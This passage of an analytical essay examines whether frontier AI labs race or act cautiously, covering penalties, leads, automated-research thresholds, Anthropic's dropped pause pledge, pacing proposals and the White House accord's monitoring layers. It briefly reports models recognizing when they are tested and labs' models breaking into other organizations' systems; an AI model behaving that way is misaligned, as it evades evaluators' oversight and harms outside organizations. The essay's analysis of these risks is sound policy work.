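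The managers who decide how much risk to take may be hard to remove. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by its founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Ordinary shareholders who lost money in an accident could not vote out the managers, so the managers' fear of dismissal depends largely on the trust. At Cruise, by contrast, most of the leadership was gone within three months of its accident.

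### Who bears the cost

An accident deters a company only to the extent that it bears the losses. Competitors may also lose customers or face new rules, and some of the harm falls on victims and the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

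Even ordinary failures may fall on someone other than the lab. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency might use it to answer customers, for example, and lose their trust when it gives bad legal advice. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for more safety training. Each business's cost per sale is

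*a* + *b*/*n*^*β*,

where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *b* is the accident cost that more data can reduce, and *β* is how quickly it falls. If *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves that cost.

The businesses generally invest more in safety than would be best for their combined profits, because having fewer accidents lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from its competitors. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider 10 and save its customers 16 in total. If the provider could raise its fees by only half of that saving, it would earn 8 and lose 2 overall, so it would not do the training.

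Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a very strict one may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers minor, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophes. The gap between the company's own cost and the total cost is probably much wider for catastrophes, since a company cannot lose more than it has.

Damage to the industry's reputation has a similar effect. Suppose an accident at one of three equal labs costs the industry $90 billion in sales. If customers blame only the lab at fault, it loses the full $90 billion. If they distrust all AI equally, each lab loses $30 billion, and the careless lab is no further behind its rivals than before. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption, a loss that labs would share.

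Punishing one lab may also make others more careful, provided they believe that care would spare them the same penalty. After the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, the analyst David Linthicum suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, Fortune reported.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

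Suppose a shortcut raises a lab's chance of coming first by 2 percentage points and its chance of a serious accident by 10. If first place is worth $1 trillion more than second, the shortcut's expected gain is $20 billion. Under the earlier condition for when a risk is worth taking, the shortcut is a bad bet only if an accident would leave the lab more than $200 billion worse off than finishing second. That is more than all the money Anthropic has raised, which Mowshowitz puts at $141 billion.

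The lab may also escape punishment. The table shows how large a loss would cancel the gain from the same shortcut, for two sizes of prize and three probabilities that an accident becomes known and leads to a penalty.

| Extra value of first place | Penalty certain | 50% chance of penalty | 10% chance of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $400 billion | $2 trillion |

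Most companies could not pay the larger figures in the bottom row, so no fine would be enough. Delay raises the figures further. For a company that discounts future money by 20 percent a year, a penalty paid three years after the accident must be 73 percent larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. If the race is over by then, the winner may also be rich enough to pay it easily.

Incidents are especially hard to detect in models that only the lab itself uses. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the inquiry to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. In October 2026, a White House task force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately.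 This requirement makes detection more likely only if labs look for incidents, and a lab that expects punishment for each one it reports has a reason not to look.

A suspension can deter a lab when a fine cannot, because it reduces the lab's chance of winning. In the example, the shortcut carries a 10 percent risk of an accident. If an accident led to a suspension that cut the lab's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the average loss would be 2 points, exactly canceling the shortcut's gain. The calculation is the same whether the prize is worth $50 billion or $1 trillion. But the suspension must come before the race ends and apply only to the lab at fault. If regulators stop every lab for the same period, no lab loses its place, and the shortcut is still worth taking.

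Cruise suffered this kind of penalty when it lost its permits 22 days after the accident, while its main rival kept driving. No frontier lab needed a comparable permit to train or sell its models in 2025, and none of the failures of released models described here stopped the developer from working on its next model.

People who think labs are careful because they fear for their reputations can point out that business customers switch suppliers quickly, and that labs' large debts and commitments make lost sales dangerous. They can also point to the risk of losing staff. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes the alarm that followed when an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that labs were "gambling with our lives". If a lab's best researchers left for a more careful rival, it would lose both money and progress, and that penalty, like a suspension, would be greater the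 more the lab stood to gain from winning the race.

The record so far better supports the view that penalties are too small, too late or too widely shared to matter. OpenAI and xAI kept raising money after their failures, and the FTC's inquiry began only after the labs' models had broken into other organizations' systems. But none of these failures was as grave or as easy to trace to one company as the death in Tempe. Customers and regulators may respond much more harshly to the first AI accident that is both, and labs that expect this already have some reason to be careful.

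## Do frontier labs behave as the models predict?

Some labs have delayed AI models or called for a slowdown, and others have hurried. Comparing this behavior with the theoretical models' predictions requires knowing how large the labs' leads are and how far away the threshold is. People outside the labs can estimate both only roughly.

### How large are the leads?

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies run on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models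 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

Open-weight models would therefore probably overtake a closed lab that stopped improving its models for six months. The figures don't measure the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models and are each other's closest rivals.

They also cover only released models, and release dates can make the wrong lab appear to lead. Suppose one lab finishes a model in June but doesn't release it until December, while a rival finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The rival appears to be two months ahead, although it was three months behind.

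Labs do hold back strong models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, was struck by how far the models available to customers lag behind those in the labs. A lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so a hidden lead may grow while rivals believe they are level.

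### How far away is the threshold?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

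If that trend continued, models would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in nine or ten months and year-long tasks (about 2,000 working hours) in 22 months. Either length could be the threshold. A model that fails half the time is far from replacing a researcher, so the threshold could take longer to reach.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, defines automated AI research more exactly. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year of progress multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81, as two normal years would.

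METR found signs that Anthropic was close to this point. Using internal data, it estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others cannot easily check METR's estimate.

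Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

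Both of DeepMind's statements could be true, because AI may contribute a great deal to research while other sources of progress slow down, which would leave the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic changed its definition in July 2026 to exclude this case, so two labs could get the same help from AI and still disagree about whether they had reached the threshold.

The leading labs are therefore probably in a close race, with a threshold that could be months or a few years away. In most of the models, these conditions make shortcuts especially tempting.

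### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped it. Semafor reports that a board member contrasted the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

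In the new policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The same reasoning appears in the models, where a lab that expects its rivals to race often does better by racing too.

Two details complicate this defense. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before any rival had forced the choice. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab also made the race somewhat safer even when its rivals kept racing. But the labs in that model put the same effort into safety, while Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being less careful.

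The distance to the threshold may also have played a part. A lab gives up little by promising to pause while the danger that would trigger the pause is years away, but much more once it is close. Anthropic reported meeting its research threshold less than nine months after dropping the pledge. If the pledge had still applied to a threshold of this kind, the company would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop.

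Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many also expected that its future efforts would include "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is some evidence against this prediction, but the company chose the length of the delay and can change its mind. Rivals deciding whether to slow down can rely more on a firm rule than on a decision each lab makes separately for every model.

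### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. The last row of the table covers the case that the commitments leave open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
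| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To be at least as careful as they are, and to delay until it is |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Nothing specific |

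The promise in the first row ends when, in Anthropic's words, "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model likewise cuts safety as its lead shrinks. The promise in the second row resembles the strategy of teams in Han and colleagues' model that start safely and then copy their rival.

One close competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the first promise, and one careless competitor from the second. The models predict the most danger in a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic has promised nothing specific for that case. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its managers.

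Secrecy weakens the promises further. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The first two promises bind it only when it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, and competitors hide their best models, so it will usually be free to continue.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the danger that other labs' models already pose, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the decision. The company must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to follow a careless rival but do not forbid it.

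OpenAI has had a similar clause. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. But if every other lab were only slightly more careful than the least careful one, that lab would still largely determine how careful the others were.

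Such policies have become common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary.

### Hurried tests and delayed releases

There is evidence of both haste and caution, sometimes at the same lab. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, after giving testers six months with GPT-4 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster, which could explain part of the cut. Shorter testing is less thorough only if it finds fewer faults.

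In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story broke during OpenAI's keynote presenting new products. Yet in the same month, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

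OpenAI's lead and its distance from the threshold probably did not change enough in those months to explain the difference. Over the same period, however, its models had broken into other organizations' systems and regulators had started to investigate. This suggests that OpenAI's expected losses from another accident mattered more than its position in the race. The evidence is weak, because different people may have made the two decisions and the second model may have been more dangerous.

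Labs can also make an AI model safer by spending money on filters and monitoring, an option that the simplest theoretical models leave out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new AI models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. A lab with this option does not have to give up as much time for safety. Competition may then affect release dates less than it affects how well the safeguards work, which is harder for outsiders to judge.

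### What have the labs promised about speed?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and neither man made any commitment.

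Later in the year, Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft safety. Frontier models, like aircraft, would have to go through technical testing. Such a law would apply to every American lab at once, so no lab would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying it.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Vonk points out that only the first of the essay's three steps was a commitment by Anthropic, which would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. The other two steps were requests to the whole industry, so Anthropic did not commit to any particular speed.

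Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other leaders had joined in. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Hassabis and Musk among the supporters, though supporting the idea did not oblige any of these leaders to slow down. They also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

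On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
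- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the whole process and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair, because audits can reduce shortcuts even if they don't slow frontier development.

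On November 30, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in his second essay on pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing itself. These principles bind nobody unless lawmakers adopt them. Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced at the same time, had an immediate effect.

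OpenAI made its own proposal that day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower.

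Kaplan responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If this training adds abilities that perplexity does not capture, labs could obey the limit and keep racing. The proposal will not bind any lab until labs agree on a measure, a limit and a way to check compliance.

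### Have leaders been more careful than followers?

The best-known delays of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both at or near the front. Among labs further back, xAI had the Grok scandals, and makers of open-weight models released systems they could not withdraw if someone found a fault. This fits the prediction that leaders take fewer risks than followers.

But the same pattern could appear even if a lab's position in the race had no effect on how careful it was. A lab can hold back an unusually dangerous model only if it has one, and the leaders build such models first. A follower's speed is also weak evidence of recklessness, because a model that only matches existing ones usually adds less danger.

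The leading labs have also behaved differently. While OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying models, Google was releasing new versions of Gemini faster, according to The News International. Google may have had less reason for alarm, or it may have seen a chance to gain on its rivals.

It is unclear whether Anthropic was leading when it announced its delay, because Mowshowitz thinks rivals' better models had slowed its revenue growth. The delay fits the prediction about leaders if Anthropic's unreleased model was ahead of everyone else's, but it contradicts the prediction about followers if the company was behind.

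The autumn's events fit the predictions about distance less well. Shortcuts should become more tempting as the threshold approaches, yet two leading labs slowed down when they were closer to it than ever. Models with a shared hazard can explain this, because growing danger can make slowing down worthwhile if each firm expects the other to follow. The summer's security incidents can also explain the slowdown, and that explanation doesn't require game theory.

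### Other reasons for the same conduct

The founders' beliefs could explain why labs in similar positions act differently. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Beliefs explain the February decision less well, because largely the same people made the pledge in 2023 and dropped it in 2026, and they gave competition as a reason. Beliefs better explain Amodei's turn to pacing, since he says faster progress changed his mind about how much caution was necessary.

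Investors can raise or lower a lab's appetite for risk. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which depends on rapid growth. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests he expected public shareholders to make caution harder, although companies have many reasons to postpone a sale. OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want growth.

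Regulation can delay a release even when the lab has not chosen to be more careful. Newsday reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, but a lab that wants government contracts or fears stricter rules may feel it has little choice. A lab may also restrain itself voluntarily to head off a law. In either case, it is responding to the government as well as to its rivals.

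National rivalry gives American labs a reason to hurry that agreements among themselves cannot remove. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, while the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months behind the public frontier. A six-week pause by all the leading American labs would use up nearly half of that gap if Chinese labs kept their pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese labs would slow down too, partly because American companies would have less capable models for them to use. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead than the length of the pause suggests.

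Finally, labs may call for a slowdown because it would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A leader might want rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow, and a follower might want a pause that gives it time to catch up. Since labs in any position can gain from calling for a slowdown, these calls are weak evidence of how much risk a lab will accept.

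A delay is better evidence, because the lab gives something up even if no other lab follows. But a short delay may sacrifice little and bring good publicity, or the model may not have been ready. The best evidence would be a lab holding back a finished model while a rival was about to release a better one.

### Too few labs to tell

Suppose three of six labs are leaders and three are followers, and two labs delay a model for safety reasons. If a lab's position has no effect on whether it delays, both will be leaders one time in five. Even if all three leaders and no followers delayed, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 20. The real evidence is weaker than this because the decisions were not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other, and both had security incidents and faced the same federal inquiry.

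The labs' conduct can therefore rule out only simple theories. Competition does not always lead labs to release models as soon as they can, since two labs held models back. Voluntary promises are not enough to remove the pressure to race, since Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise and cited its rivals. But evidence from a handful of firms over one year cannot show whether a lead makes a lab more careful, or whether labs become bolder as they near the threshold.

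More delays would help to separate the explanations, provided that outsiders knew how advanced each lab's unreleased models were at the time. Evaluators inside several labs could record this and publish it later, once it would no longer help competitors. Delays that came mostly when labs were ahead would support the theory of leads, but if they came mostly after accidents or new government demands, whatever the lab's position, the damage an accident would do would be the better explanation.
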